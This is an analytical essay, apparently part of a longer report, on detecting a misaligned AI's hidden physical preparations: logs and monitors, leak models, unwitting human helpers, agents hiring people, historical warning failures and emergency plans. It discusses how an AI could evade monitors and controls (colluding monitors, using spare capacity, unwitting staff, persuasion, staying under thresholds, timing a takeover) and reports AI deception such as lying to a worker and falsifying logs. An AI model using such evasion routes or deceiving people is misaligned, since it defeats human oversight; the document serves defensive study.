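A scenario can show that events fit together without showing that they are likely. Kokotajlo and colleagues called their scenario, AI 2027, a best guess, warned that their uncertainty increased substantially after 2026, and later explained that 2027 had been their most likely year for human-level AI, with their median estimates somewhat later. The ending also requires that OpenBrain let Agent-5 design much of the system that monitors it, that the government refuse a Chinese offer to pause, and that the Chinese AI, which understands what is happening, make a deal with Agent-5 instead of exposing it. But the story does not depend on superhuman persuasion. AI 2027 argues that it would make sense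 even if Agent-5 were no better at politics than a typical corporate lobbyist.

The AI-run laboratories of 2026, such as AutoDNA and the Toronto group's, were much more limited and still relied on people for supplies, repairs or approval of plans. Factories worldwide were installing robots at about one twenty-fourth of the scenario's rate.

AutoDNA's division of labour is concerning because the AI chooses the steps of an experiment. Someone who refills a bottle can see how much of a chemical the laboratory uses, but may not know why.

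### Logs, other AIs and missing output

Authorised work leaves better records than secret work. The UN required monthly reports from Al Hakam on its raw materials, water use and quality control, and Iraq supplied them. Such reports are of limited use if the suspect writes all of them. Iraq's imports of growth medium were more revealing because records of the sales also existed abroad. An AI that ran a factory might also keep the factory's books, so auditors would need something to check them against, such as suppliers' invoices and electricity meter readings. In a draft essay on preventing AI takeover, awestover proposes inspecting AI-run factories and storing logs of AI systems' actions where the systems cannot alter them.

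People could not read all these logs, but other AIs could, and they could examine 100,000 alarms far faster than human inspectors. In *AI 2027*, this safeguard fails because the older monitors are too weak to understand the newer system and the strongest monitor is on the newer system's side. awestover suggests using AIs from competing companies, since these AIs may be less likely to collude, and having them review older records.

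Reviewing records late reduces the warning time. In the earlier example of a 12-month project with a detection rate of 5 percent a month, a three-month delay would cut the period in which a warning helps from six months to three, and the chance of detecting the project in time from 26 to 14 percent. Reviewing records late is still better than not reviewing them, especially if the project takes years.

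An AI with little spare capacity would also have to take resources away from its authorised work. Suppose an automated laboratory can run 1,000 tests a month and its owners need all of them. A hidden project that used 50 would leave the owners 5 percent short, which they would probably notice if output normally varied by 1 percent. If the laboratory had 300 unused tests a month, the project could use those and the owners would still get every test they needed. Owners could therefore make diversion easier to detect by keeping AI-run equipment fully booked. They would also need to know how much the AI could produce, since a very capable AI might meet all its targets with time to spare.

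Such accounts are hard to keep in biology. Microorganisms multiply, so a small missing sample can matter as much as a large one. After eight years of inspections and Iraq's own admissions, the United Nations (1999) reported that it still could not draw up a material balance for the country's biological programme, because neither side of the balance had a firm basis. Inspectors could tell from the growth medium that Iraq was hiding something, but not exactly how much.

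The argument from diversion also assumes that the AI's goals require different work from what its owners want. In the race ending, most of the new factories' output goes into building more factories and robots, which both the governments and the AI want at that stage. An auditor who accounted for every robot would find nothing wrong until the AI began work that nobody had asked for, such as making the biological weapons. By then it would already have the factories, so the years spent building them would add nothing to the warning time.

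## Human helpers as a source of leaks and of concealment

An AI whose owners had not given it laboratories and robots would need people to do its physical work. In Scientific American, Vermeer lists the ability to persuade people to help among the things an AI would need to cause extinction. Anyone it hired might talk to the police, a journalist or a friend. But people also make a project look ordinary, because a supplier has little reason to question an order from a company with a real director, a bank account and someone who answers the phone.

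Hiring people can therefore raise the detection rate or lower it, depending mostly on what they know.

### Four kinds of helper

| Helper | What the person knows | What the person could report | How the person helps to hide the project |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaware contractor | One ordinary job, such as a delivery or a repair | An address, a date and a payment, if an investigator asked | Adds a normal transaction to the project's records |
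| Paid and incurious worker | That something is odd, but not why | The odd request and the account that paid for it | Does strange work without asking for a reason |
| Deceived employee | Much of the work and a false reason for it | Details of equipment, materials and colleagues | Sincerely repeats the false reason to visitors |
| Willing ally | That an AI is in charge, and at least part of its aim | The plan itself | Signs contracts and lies to inspectors |

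Aum Shinrikyo used several kinds of helpers at once, including firms that sold it ordinary equipment without knowing what it was for and members who willingly made its nerve gas.

Helpers can also change from one kind to another. An incurious worker may read a news story and realise what the odd job was for. A deceived employee who learns the truth has to choose between reporting it and becoming an ally. Deceived employees would probably make the best informants, because they know a lot and never agreed to the real aim. Willing allies know more, but they may stay silent because they believe in the project or fear prison.

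### Grimes's model of how long secrets last

Grimes (2016), in *On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs*, estimated how long a group can keep a secret. Grimes, a physicist, wanted to show that a faked moon landing or a suppressed cure for cancer would have come to light long ago. He assumed that everyone who knows the secret has the same small chance, p, of exposing it each year, whether on purpose or by accident, and that one leak is enough. If N people know, the chance of at least one leak in a year is

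φ = 1 − (1 − p)^N

The chance that the secret is out after t years is then

L = 1 − exp(−φt)

This is the detection formula from the warning-time calculation, with φ in place of λ and years in place of months. It covers only leaks from people who know the secret, so discoveries by outsiders would add to the chance of detection.

To estimate p, Grimes used three American scandals and assumed that each had at least a 50 percent chance of coming out by the time it did.

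| Scandal | People counted | Years until exposure | Estimated leaks per million people per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| The National Security Agency's PRISM surveillance programme | 30,000 | 6 | 4.09 |
| The Tuskegee study, which left Black men's syphilis untreated | 6,700 | 25 | 4.20 |
| Misleading forensic evidence from the FBI's laboratory | 500 | 6 | 245 |

Grimes used the lowest estimate, about four leaks per million people per year, because it was the most favorable to conspirators. If 1,000 people know a secret, φ is 0.41 percent a year, and the chance of a leak within two years is about 0.8 percent. If 100,000 people know, φ is 34 percent a year, and the chance is about 49 percent.

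The FBI estimate gives a very different result. At that rate, 1,000 people would have a 35 percent chance of exposing the secret within two years, but 20 people would have only about a 1 percent chance. On these figures, leaks give little protection against a small project.

### Corrections and criticism

Five weeks later, *Correction* (Grimes, 2016) fixed an error that affected cases where the number of people keeping the secret changes. Originally, the calculated chance that a secret had come out could fall as the conspirators died, even though a secret can't become unknown again once it is out. The corrected formula adds up φ over the whole period. The results for a constant number of people, including the two-year examples above, did not change.

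The time unit also affects the results for large groups. Since φ is a probability, it cannot exceed 1 per year, so the model gives at most a 63 percent chance of exposure within a year even if everyone on Earth knows the secret. *Medical disinformation and the unviable nature of COVID-19 conspiracy theories* (Grimes, 2021) measures time in weeks, which largely removes the problem. A secret shared by 714,000 drug company employees takes about 3.2 years to reach a 95 percent chance of exposure in the 2016 paper, while one shared by 887,000 takes 45 weeks in the 2021 paper. Most of the difference comes from the change of unit. Using weeks would raise the result for 100,000 people over two years from 49 to about 55 percent.

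Philosophers have raised more serious objections. Hagen (2022), in *Do Conspiracies Tend to Fail?*, points out that all three scandals became public and that nobody knows how many similar secrets were kept. Leaving out the kept secrets makes the estimate of p too high. Historians of secret nuclear programmes face the same problem.

Hagen also objects that Grimes counted everyone at each institution, which makes p look too low. The 30,000 people in the PRISM case were the agency's entire staff, and Grimes accepts that far fewer probably knew. If only 300 had known, the estimate would be 409 leaks per million people per year, and 1,000 people would be as likely to expose a secret as 100,000 were in the example above. Grimes thinks his cautious choices outweigh the bias from using exposed cases, but he has no way to measure that bias.

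Hagen also objects, partly following the philosopher M Dentith, that none of the three whistleblowers had taken part in the wrongdoing. They worked for the institutions involved and discovered what their colleagues were doing. This criticism offers more hope of a warning, because it means an AI would have to worry about people who work near its project as well as those it has let in on the secret.

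Hagen adds that many conspiracies need only temporary secrecy, and that people often ignore leaks. An AI's preparations would need to stay secret only until nobody could stop the AI. A helper who reported that an AI was plotting might also have trouble being believed.

### Why unaware helpers don't count

Grimes specifies that N includes only people who know enough to expose the secret. He thinks nearly every scientist in a field would have to know about a scientific fraud, but a construction project can hide its purpose from most of its workers, as the Manhattan Project did. An AI could employ 100,000 people while only five knew its aim, and Grimes's formula would then give almost no chance of a leak.

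Helpers who don't know about the plan can still contribute to its detection. A driver might remember a delivery, and a plumber might remember an unusual drain. Neither knows there is a plan to report, so investigators would have to find both people and work out what their memories mean together. Hiring more unaware helpers creates more of this partial evidence, but it doesn't increase the number of people who might report the plan to the police.

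### AI agents that hire people

Before OpenAI released its model GPT-4 in 2023, testers from the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit, had it ask a worker on the website TaskRabbit to solve a CAPTCHA, a puzzle meant to keep bots out. The worker jokingly asked whether it was a robot. GPT-4 replied that it had a vision impairment, and the worker solved the puzzle. A researcher operated the website for the model, so the episode showed that GPT-4 would lie to a worker but not that it could hire one on its own.

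By 2026, AI agents could hire people themselves. RentAHuman, a website that opened that February, lets agents advertise paid tasks for people. According to Semafor's *AI agents turn to humans for paid manual labor tasks*, one agent helping to run a convention detected that beer was running low and paid a person to deliver more.

*Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans* (Mehta and Deshkumar, 2026) examined all 303 tasks publicly visible on the site on 20 February. Customers had posted 99 of them, or 32.7 percent, through connections designed for software instead of the ordinary web page. A person could have been behind any of these, and software could also have used the web page, so the figure is not a count of tasks from autonomous agents. The median pay was $25, and the tasks had attracted 50,953 applications, an average of 168 each, so an AI could easily have found people to do simple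 errands.

Few of those volunteers could have known who was hiring them. The site's data listed the customer as "human" for 300 of the 303 tasks, including all 99 that came through the software connections.

A later count, in *Measuring Proof Burden in Public Bounty Listings* (YeckehZaare, 2026), did find some tasks with labels that named an AI. It covered 779 tasks collected at the end of May, all but one from RentAHuman. Of these, 676 were labelled "human", 72 named an agent or bot as the customer and 31 were labelled "other". The 72 came from only 20 account names, and nobody can check the labels. Just under half of all the tasks involved physical action. More than half of the 779 had already been cancelled, so an advertisement is weak evidence that anybody did the work.

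RentAHuman's founder told El País in October that most tasks come from people who run or use agents. *Hire a human* (Pérez Colomé, 2026) reports that one customer offered €9 to anyone who would film themselves walking slowly in circles for ten minutes outside the city hall in Porto, Portugal. The advertisement gave no reason, but somebody did it. The task was probably harmless, but it shows that some people will do strange work for a small payment without knowing why.

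*The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026), a legal paper, argues that AI agents could commit physical crimes by hiring people to carry out the physical acts. This is true of errands, but a laboratory project would need the same skilled people for months, giving them more time to become curious.

### An AI as a boss

The startup Andon Labs tested longer-term employment in San Francisco. It gave Luna, an agent running on Anthropic's Claude, $100,000 and a credit card, and told it to open a profitable shop. According to The Indian Express' *AI hiring humans?*, Luna had created profiles on three websites and published a job advertisement within five minutes. It then held about 20 video interviews with its camera off, hired two people and found contractors to paint the shop, which opened in April 2026.

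Some applicants didn't realise that they were talking to an AI. SFist's *New Boutique in SF's Cow Hollow Is Completely Run by AI* (2026) reports that, at the start of their interviews, Luna did not tell the two people it hired that their boss would be an AI. But when one applicant mentioned the missing picture, Luna replied that it was an AI and had no face, according to News Anyway's *Luna AI Firing Decision Exposes the Passivity Problem at AI-Run Stores* (2026).

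Luna was much worse at managing people than at finding them. It forgot to schedule anyone for the opening day. In August, *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* (Stan, 2026) reported that Luna had dismissed an employee who had been late for 17 of 23 shifts. Luna had forgotten its own attendance policy and acted only after Andon Labs told it to look for one. An employer this forgetful would struggle to keep a cover story consistent for two years, though later models may not have the same weakness.

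People at Andon Labs also signed the lease, helped with permits and became the workers' legal employer, which Luna could not easily have done alone. A misaligned AI would also need somebody to take legal responsibility, and that person would see more of the project than a painter or a driver would.

### A research centre with unwitting staff

A recent case shows how long-term employees can work for a hidden employer, although people ran the operation and used AI only as a tool. On 8 October 2026 OpenAI announced that it had banned ChatGPT accounts belonging to a Russian influence campaign in Latin America. *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (Antoniuk, 2026) describes how the operators set up the Social Research Center, which claimed to study the Indian diaspora in the region. They appear to have controlled it through an invented person.

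The centre hired local people, who interviewed experts and wrote reports for its website. OpenAI concluded that these employees "had no idea that they were working for a Russian operation" and did their research in good faith. Much of what the centre published was their original work. They were deceived employees, in the terms used above, and their honest research gave the organisation a believable purpose. OpenAI called the centre the most complex front it had disrupted in two and a half years, according to CNA's *Russian fake think-tank with real employees exposed in 'most complex' influence operation*.

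CNA reports that OpenAI found references to the centre in internal reports that the operators had written with ChatGPT. The employees suspected nothing, so they had nothing to report. This suggests that records of what an AI wrote and planned could be more useful for detecting its preparations than its helpers' testimony.

The case is less informative about dangerous physical work. Interviewing an expert looks the same whoever is paying for it, but employees who handled hazardous materials would be more likely to ask what the work was for, and some would have the training to notice if the answer made no sense.

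### Making helpers more likely to report

Identity checks by suppliers could force a hidden AI to involve people who know more. An AI that can order anonymously may need no human helper except a delivery driver, but if the supplier has to speak to a named buyer and ask who will use the goods, the AI needs someone who can answer, probably a deceived employee or a willing ally. The checks would work better if they also covered whoever was instructing the buyer.

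Online labour markets currently do more to verify workers' identities than customers'. YeckehZaare found that 31 percent of tasks asked workers to prove who they were, while workers could not verify the customer's label. A website could confirm customers' identities, tell workers when an AI had written a task, and screen the tasks. Mehta and Deshkumar wrote seven simple rules that flagged 52 of their 303 tasks as suspicious, with one false alarm. But they wrote the rules after classifying those tasks by hand, so the rules would probably do worse on new ones. The rules would also miss a harmful project split into harmless errands.

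Contract laboratories, which run experiments for paying customers, may also see only part of a project. The founder of Mithril Medicine split one legitimate project among 11 of them. The law could require laboratories to record the purpose of each order and report any that make no sense. This would help most if all the reports went to one office that could compare them. Most reports would concern innocent work, and laboratories might object that reporting would expose their customers' trade secrets.

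People who notice something wrong also need someone who will listen. Frederic Whitehurst, who exposed problems at the FBI laboratory, wrote several hundred letters to his superiors from 1992, and they ignored him. Peter Buxtun went to the press about the Tuskegee study after his managers did not take his concerns seriously. Both men had noticed the problems years before the public found out. A channel to an outside authority could have shortened the delay, particularly if the law had protected them from retaliation.

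Existing legal protection for whistleblowers is uneven. The European Union's 2019 whistleblower directive covers contractors and suppliers' workers as well as employees, but only when they report breaches of certain areas of EU law. California's 2025 law on advanced AI protects AI developers' employees whose job is to deal with the most serious risks. A technician at a contract laboratory who became suspicious of a customer would have to rely on other laws. A duty to investigate odd reports may matter as much as legal protection, since a helper who knows only a fragment of the plan cannot prove that anyone has broken the law.

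### If the AI is very persuasive

A sufficiently persuasive AI could weaken all these measures, for example by giving a worried employee a convincing explanation or recruiting an ally to pass the identity check. But it would still have to succeed with nearly everyone who knew about the project. Suppose 20 people know, and the AI has a 95 percent chance of keeping each of them quiet until the end. If their decisions are independent, the chance that nobody talks is 36 percent. It rises to 82 percent if the AI's chance with each person is 99 percent, or to 77 percent if the chance stays at 95 percent but only five people know. A persuasive AI with few helpers would therefore be hard to expose through leaks.

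Luuk considers this objection in *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence*. He accepts that an AI might manipulate people, and that it could defeat weak systems faster by making many attempts. But he argues that persuading one person should not be enough to gain control of anything critical. His main safeguard is separation of duties, where different people must request, approve and carry out a dangerous action. He also recommends checking identities independently and confirming approvals through a separate channel or with a physical key.

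If an AI had a 50 percent chance of persuading each approver, it would get past three independent approvers only 12.5 percent of the time. With a 90 percent chance, it would succeed 73 percent of the time. Separation of duties would then stop only about a quarter of attempts, although anyone who refused could raise the alarm. The approvers' decisions might also not be independent, especially if all three asked the same AI for advice. A rule that requires an approver to inspect the goods in person is harder to get around by persuasion than one that requires only a signature.

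Luuk also recognises that companies have commercial reasons to give AI agents broad access and to remove approval steps that slow them down. Separation of duties protects only the steps that somebody has thought to guard. A hospital might require two people to release a dangerous sample but only one to order ordinary pumps. If an AI could build what it needed from such purchases, it would have to persuade very few people.

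## Whether a warning would lead to action in time

The formula for warning time counts from the moment somebody recognises a preparation. That person may be a customs analyst or a laboratory technician with no power to stop it. People in authority then also have to recognise the threat, find out who is behind it, decide what to do and act. Police can search a warehouse in an afternoon, but if it takes three months to convince a minister, two to discover who is really renting the warehouse and one to agree on a search, the response takes six months, which is too late to stop a project that needed only five more.

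### Pearl Harbor and the problem of recognition

A government can have evidence of a coming attack without recognising it. Roberta Wohlstetter's *Pearl Harbor* (1962) describes how the clues to Japan's attack on the American fleet in December 1941 were scattered across several agencies. Some were lost in what she called noise, signals that pointed elsewhere, such as to a Japanese advance into Siberia. Bureaucracy delayed others, and secrecy kept some from the people who needed them. History News Network's *Roberta Wohlstetter* adds that officials had become less alert because earlier signs of an attack had not been followed by one.

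Even an explicit warning did not help much. On 27 November the Navy sent its commander in Hawaii a war warning, but the likely targets it listed were in South-East Asia. The Army's commander there worried mainly about sabotage, so he parked his aircraft close together to make them easier to guard, which also made them easier to bomb. On the morning of the attack, radar operators saw a large formation approaching about 50 minutes before the first bombs fell. The officer they told assumed it was American bombers due from California.

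American officials in 1941 at least expected a war with Japan. In the foreword to Wohlstetter's book, the economist Thomas Schelling warned of "a poverty of expectations", by which he meant watching for familiar dangers instead of likely ones. A police officer who finds an odd laboratory will think of drugs, fraud or terrorism long before thinking of an AI. The mistake might not matter if the officer closes the laboratory anyway, unless the AI has others.

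### Leaders who hear a warning and wait

The political scientist Richard Betts blamed leaders more than analysts. In *Analysis, War, and Decision* (1978), he argued that most major failures came from the psychology of the people in charge, who often heard correct estimates and dismissed them. He made the same case in *Surprise Attack* (1982), with examples that include Pearl Harbor, the Korean War and three Arab-Israeli conflicts.

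In 1973, for example, Israel had plenty of evidence that Egypt and Syria were massing troops, but its military intelligence chiefs believed that Egypt would not attack until it had weapons that could reach Israeli airfields. In May, Israel had prepared for an attack that never came, which made the sceptics look right. Early on 6 October, a well-placed Egyptian source told Israeli intelligence that war would start that day. Israel's plans assumed it would have at least 48 hours to call up its reserves, but it had about ten hours, and its leaders spent several of them arguing over how many soldiers to mobilise.

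Betts doubted that reorganising intelligence agencies would solve this, and thought that remedies such as appointing a devil's advocate or always planning for the worst case were either impractical for busy leaders or created new problems. For instance, an adviser who always assumes the worst will raise so many alarms that leaders stop listening.

Both scholars mostly studied disasters. When governments acted quickly and quietly on a warning, they may have prevented a war that historians would otherwise have studied, so governments may respond well more often than these cases suggest. The cases do show that good evidence does not guarantee timely action, even when the threat is a foreign army whose tanks and aircraft everyone understands.

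### The first weeks of COVID-19

In early 2020 many governments recognised the threat of COVID-19, knew its cause and still lost weeks before acting. On 31 December 2019 the World Health Organization (WHO) learned of a cluster of unexplained pneumonia cases in Wuhan, China. Scientists published the virus's genome on 11 January. Chinese officials confirmed on 20 January that the virus spread between people, and closed off Wuhan three days later. On 30 January the WHO declared an international emergency, its highest formal alert at the time.

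The WHO declared COVID-19 an international emergency on 30 January 2020. The United States declared a national emergency 43 days later, on 13 March, and Britain ordered people to stay at home on 23 March. If infections double every four days, they grow about 1,700-fold in 43 days. An independent panel that reviewed the response for the WHO called February 2020 a lost month.

South Korea and Taiwan had much the same information and acted sooner. Taiwan started checking passengers from Wuhan on 31 December, and only seven people there died of COVID-19 in 2020. South Korean officials asked companies to develop tests on 27 January, when the country had four confirmed cases, and approved the first test eight days later. They could do this because the country had created an emergency approval procedure in response to an outbreak of MERS, another coronavirus. In the United States, the government's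 test kits were faulty, and until 29 February regulators required qualified laboratories to get approval before using their own tests.

The evidence of a virus also gets stronger every week, because more people fall ill. Someone who delays a decision about a hidden laboratory may have no better evidence a month later, particularly if an AI is working to hide it.

### Cuba in 1962

Early warning did work in the Cuban missile crisis. Soviet ships began delivering medium-range nuclear missiles to Cuba in September 1962, the same month American intelligence concluded that the Soviet Union would probably not do this. An American spy plane photographed the launch sites on 14 October, analysts identified them the next day, and President John F. Kennedy heard about them on the 16th. A naval blockade took effect on 24 October. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, agreed to remove the missiles on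 28 October, two weeks after the photographs were taken.

The photographs shortened the first two steps to a couple of days, since they left little doubt about what the objects were or who had sent them. The decision took most of a week, and the extra time probably made the country safer. Many of Kennedy's advisers first favoured bombing the sites. Tierney, in *Pearl Harbor in Reverse*, quotes George Ball of the State Department telling his colleagues that an attack without warning would be like Pearl Harbor. Kennedy chose the blockade. He did not know that Soviet forces in Cuba already had nuclear warheads for short-range weapons, which they might have used against an invasion.

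The warning in Cuba did not stop the preparations in time. American analysts thought the medium-range launch sites had become usable before the crisis ended. Kennedy got the missiles removed because he could bargain with Khrushchev, whose country could have been destroyed in a war. Kennedy promised not to invade Cuba and secretly agreed to withdraw American missiles from Turkey. Governments that discovered a misaligned AI's laboratory might not know what the AI wanted, whether it would keep a promise, or how to contact it.

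### Finding out who is responsible

When RAND tested how American officials might respond to an AI crisis, the participants spent much of the discussion on who was behind the attack. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four exercises in which analysts and current and former officials played the president's senior security advisers. In the scenario, a cyberattack has taken over vehicles, drones and parts of the power and water systems, 26 people in Los Angeles have died, and nobody knows who did it. One week later in the game, the players learn that AI agents are responsible and are spreading through computer networks worldwide.

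During the first round, the players found that their best responses were incompatible. If China had launched the attack, they wanted to mobilise quickly to deter it from moving against Taiwan. If a rogue AI had done it, they needed China's help to lock down networks. They could still agree on what they called no-regret options, such as protecting military communications and isolating data centres that the attackers might have compromised. But many said that by the time they knew an AI was to blame, an effective response might be nearly impossible. They also had no plan for identifying and shutting down compromised systems, and doubted that the government had the means to do so.

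These were two-hour games with a deliberately severe scenario, so they show what the players thought was missing, not how a real government would perform. The AI in the games had also already attacked, and its victims would have had less evidence if they had found only a suspicious shipment. But police can seize a shipment before they know who ordered it. Attribution matters more afterwards, because closing a laboratory does not stop an AI that is still running in a data centre and can hire another laboratory.

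### The debate about warning shots

In discussions of AI risk, a warning shot is an incident that reveals the danger without being the final catastrophe. Yudkowsky and Soares doubt that one would lead to a good response. In *Will there be warning shots?*, on their book's website, they argue that an AI capable of killing everyone would not make a clumsy attempt that gave people time to stop it, so an early disaster would almost certainly involve a weaker AI. People could then draw the wrong lesson. For example, if a terrorist used AI to make a biological weapon, AI companies might say that the real problem was misuse and that they needed to build better AI to defend against it.

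Yudkowsky and Soares also say there was little reaction when AI models lied to their developers and tried to escape in laboratory tests. COVID-19 did not lead to a global ban on experiments that make viruses more dangerous, although many scientists thought a laboratory accident might have started the pandemic. They contrast these cases with the Apollo 1 fire, which killed three astronauts in 1967. NASA's engineers understood their spacecraft well enough to work out the probable cause and fix it. AI developers train their models instead of assembling them from known parts, so they cannot trace a failure in the same way.

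Some writers on AI safety are more hopeful that warnings will at least come. A misaligned AI might overestimate itself because models are much better at some tasks than at others. It might also try something before it was ready because developers replace their models often and it expected to be replaced. Governments are usually better at reacting to a failure than at preventing one they have never seen. Those who hold this view want people to plan now for ambiguous incidents, though some worry that exaggerating weak evidence would make the public stop believing such evidence.

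AI governance researchers who want to halt the development of superintelligence have listed the conditions under which a warning shot could bring about a halt. It would have to be plausible, come early enough, and be sudden, unexpected and visceral so that people noticed it. The public would have to blame AI and conclude that they wanted less of it, and a workable policy would have to be ready. A pandemic would be visceral, but it might be impossible to prove that AI had helped to cause it. An AI-assisted attack on a power grid might be easier to attribute to AI, but it could lead governments to buy more AI for defence.

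The discovery of a secret preparation would do badly on this list. It could come early, but a rented building full of equipment has no victims and wouldn't make a striking photograph. However, stopping one project is much easier than stopping a whole industry. Police can search a building with a judge's approval, without millions of people having to change their minds about AI. Yudkowsky and Soares's argument applies more strongly to the later decision about whether to shut down the profitable AI that planned the project.

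Events in 2026 gave some early evidence that governments would respond to a warning, but only modestly. According to VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, nearly 700 agents built with OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a safety exercise and tried to hide it by falsifying logs. Australia later said that an OpenAI agent had breached a government health data portal. People could attribute both incidents to AI, but neither led to a halt. The news site Arab48 did report, however, that according to the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, American and Chinese officials had discussed uncontrolled agents before their September summit.

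### Emergency plans

Researchers had already identified most of the gaps in American planning by 2024. In *AI Emergency Preparedness*, Wasil, Smith and colleagues (2024) imagined a company whose AI speeds up AI research tenfold and is becoming able to deceive its overseers. They proposed that within 48 hours of spotting the warning signs, the government should stop the system's development, secure its weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) and bring AI and security experts together. They noted that the government's National Preparedness Report did not cover AI risks, and that worried employees might not know whom to contact. They also proposed measures including monthly interviews with researchers at AI companies, a hotline with trained staff, inspectors inside the companies, agreed triggers for emergency plans, and regular drills.

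The plan depends on catching the AI while it is still on the company's computers, which is much easier than finding copies elsewhere. It also relied partly on reports that companies had to make under President Joe Biden's executive order, which President Donald Trump revoked in January 2025.

A year later, *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025) still found no clear threshold at which a loss of control over an AI should trigger an emergency response. It warned that containment might fail if the AI had acquired substantial resources before anyone detected it. China had meanwhile added AI security incidents to its national emergency plan, alongside earthquakes and epidemics, according to *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk* (2025). Including them makes it more likely that some official is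 responsible for the problem, but does not specify what that official should do.

*AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) focuses on carrying out a response. It recommends increasingly drastic steps against a hostile AI. Authorities would start by monitoring more closely and isolating particular systems, then shut down parts of the network and data centres, and in the worst case cut off electricity and industrial production. They would have to remove the AI before restoring services, because a dormant copy could start again.

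The last of these steps could kill many people, because hospitals, water systems and food supplies need power. Gruetzemacher therefore wants countries to prepare for shutdowns by stockpiling food and medicine and arranging backup power. Leaders who know that people will survive a shutdown are more likely to order one in time, so these preparations could speed up the decision. He does not cover how to detect and verify a threat.

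### Channels between governments

On 25 September 2026 the White House said that the United States and China would set up a channel for AI incidents. Talks on AI's risks would continue by November, according to *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026), published by Axios. Chinese officials confirmed the agreement the next day (*U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI*, 2026).

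The channel could be most useful for working out who was behind an attack. If the players in RAND's exercises had been able to ask Beijing whether it was suffering the same attack, they might have ruled out war sooner. A denial of responsibility would prove little by itself, since a guilty government would also deny it, but the two sides could exchange technical evidence.

The U.S.-China alert channel could pass on only incidents that somebody had already detected. The two countries were still developing it in mid-November, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Develop Direct Alert Channel for Superintelligence Incidents* (2026). The White House document did not specify which agencies would run the channel, how it would work or which incidents would qualify, according to Arab48. Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy, told VOA that both governments would first have to require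 their AI companies to report serious incidents, then agree on a threshold for telling each other. He thought an agent breaking into computer systems was a likely trigger. A strange order for laboratory equipment would probably not qualify, even if it were the only sign of something worse.

Governments can also stop answering each other's calls. China suspended a hotline with the United States in August 2022 after Nancy Pelosi, then speaker of the House of Representatives, visited Taiwan. UA.News' *US and China agree to develop crisis communication* reports that the two countries agreed to restore it in November 2023 but made little use of it. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026), in *Before the first AI crisis*, argue that the two governments need to be in the habit of talking before an emergency.

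In the Paris Call, a declaration signed on 9 November 2026, governments and companies promised to strengthen early warning and the reporting of serious incidents, including possible losses of control, according to ABC Color's *Macron reúne a gobiernos y empresas tecnológicas para impulsar la seguridad* (2026). Governments plan confidential channels for whistleblowers, and developers promised to build ways to interrupt their models. If they keep these promises, a worried employee could report concerns confidentially and someone could switch the model off.

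But Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026) found no timetable or penalties in the French presidency's statement. The Next Web reported that the United States, China, Google and Meta were not among the signatories, so an alert might not reach the governments and companies that most needed it.

### Partial evidence and false alarms

Officials would usually have to decide with incomplete evidence. One agency might know about a payment, another about a delivery, and an AI company about some odd messages. An AI that knew how people investigate would also try to give each of these an innocent explanation. By the time the evidence was conclusive, the project might be nearly complete. Schelling wrote that people often don't act until they are certain the moment has come, and by then it is usually too late (quoted in SKMurphy, *Thomas Schelling on Strategic Surprise*, 2018).

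Waiting for better evidence can still be sensible. Blum and Paté-Cornell, in *Probabilistic Warnings in National Security Crises*, model an analyst who must choose between warning a leader now and waiting to learn more. The right choice depends partly on how long a response takes. If a project is six months from completion, investigators can spend up to four months collecting evidence and making the decision if stopping the project takes two months, but only one month if stopping it takes five.

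Acting on a false alarm can also kill people. The United States and Britain invaded Iraq in 2003 largely because they believed it was hiding weapons of mass destruction. The discovery of Iraq's real secret programmes in the 1990s had made this easier to believe. Investigators later found no stockpiles, and more than 100,000 civilians died violently after the invasion. A government that attacked another country's data centre on weak evidence could make a similar mistake.

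A simple rule balances the two kinds of error. An action is worth taking if

p × H > C

where p is the chance that the threat is real, H the harm the action would then prevent, and C its cost. Suppose that closing a laboratory for a month costs $1 million and would prevent $10 billion of harm if the suspicion were right. The closure is worthwhile if p exceeds one in 10,000. In the earlier example of a test that flags about 100,000 innocent projects and 90 hostile ones, one alarm in 1,100 was real, so the rule favours closing every flagged site. That would cost about $100 billion, and a government that did it would soon face lawsuits and angry voters.

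Checking each site first, at $10,000 per site, would reduce the total to about $2 billion if the check were as accurate as the first test. But it would miss 9 of the 90 hostile projects, and those 9 would do $90 billion of harm. The check would save slightly more than it loses, and only if it were done before the remaining projects finished. The rule is even harder to apply when H is human extinction, because it can then justify almost any action on almost any suspicion.

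### Thresholds agreed beforehand

Officials can have some of these arguments before an emergency. They might agree, for example, that two independent warning signs will trigger an inspection within 48 hours, and that a false answer to an inspector will suspend the AI's access to the laboratory. Deciding faster would help most against short projects, which leave the least time for a response.

Gruetzemacher compares automatic measures to the rules that halt trading when share prices fall sharply and to the emergency shutdown of a nuclear reactor. He recommends them mainly for accidents, in which several AI systems interact harmfully without any of them intending it. A hostile AI adapts, so he wants people to authorise each step against it. If such an AI knew the threshold for an automatic measure, it could also stay just below it, which is a reason to keep some triggers secret and add random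 inspections.

Automatic responses should also be easy to undo. In September 1983 a Soviet early-warning system reported five incoming American missiles. The officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, correctly told his superiors that it was a false alarm. An automatic counterattack would have started a nuclear war, whereas a laboratory that closes because of a false alarm can reopen the following week.

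### An AI that expects discovery

An AI that thought people were about to find it might act before its preparations were complete. In *The rational timing of surprise*, Axelrod (1979) analysed a similar choice for governments that have cracked a code or built a secret weapon. Using such an advantage usually reveals it, so a government has to decide whether to use it now or save it for a more important occasion. It has less reason to wait the more likely the secret is to come out anyway.

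Suppose an AI's plan has a 30 percent chance of success today and would have a 90 percent chance in a year, and that anyone who discovers it can stop it at once. With a detection rate of 5 percent a month, the AI has a 55 percent chance of staying hidden for the year. Waiting therefore gives it a 49 percent chance of success overall, so it waits. If the detection rate is 15 percent, waiting gives it only a 15 percent chance, so it does better to act immediately. The better choice switches from waiting to acting at a detection rate of about 9 percent. Better monitoring still helps people, since it lowers the AI's best chance from 49 to 30 percent, but someone who assumed the AI would wait might expect that chance to fall to 15 percent.

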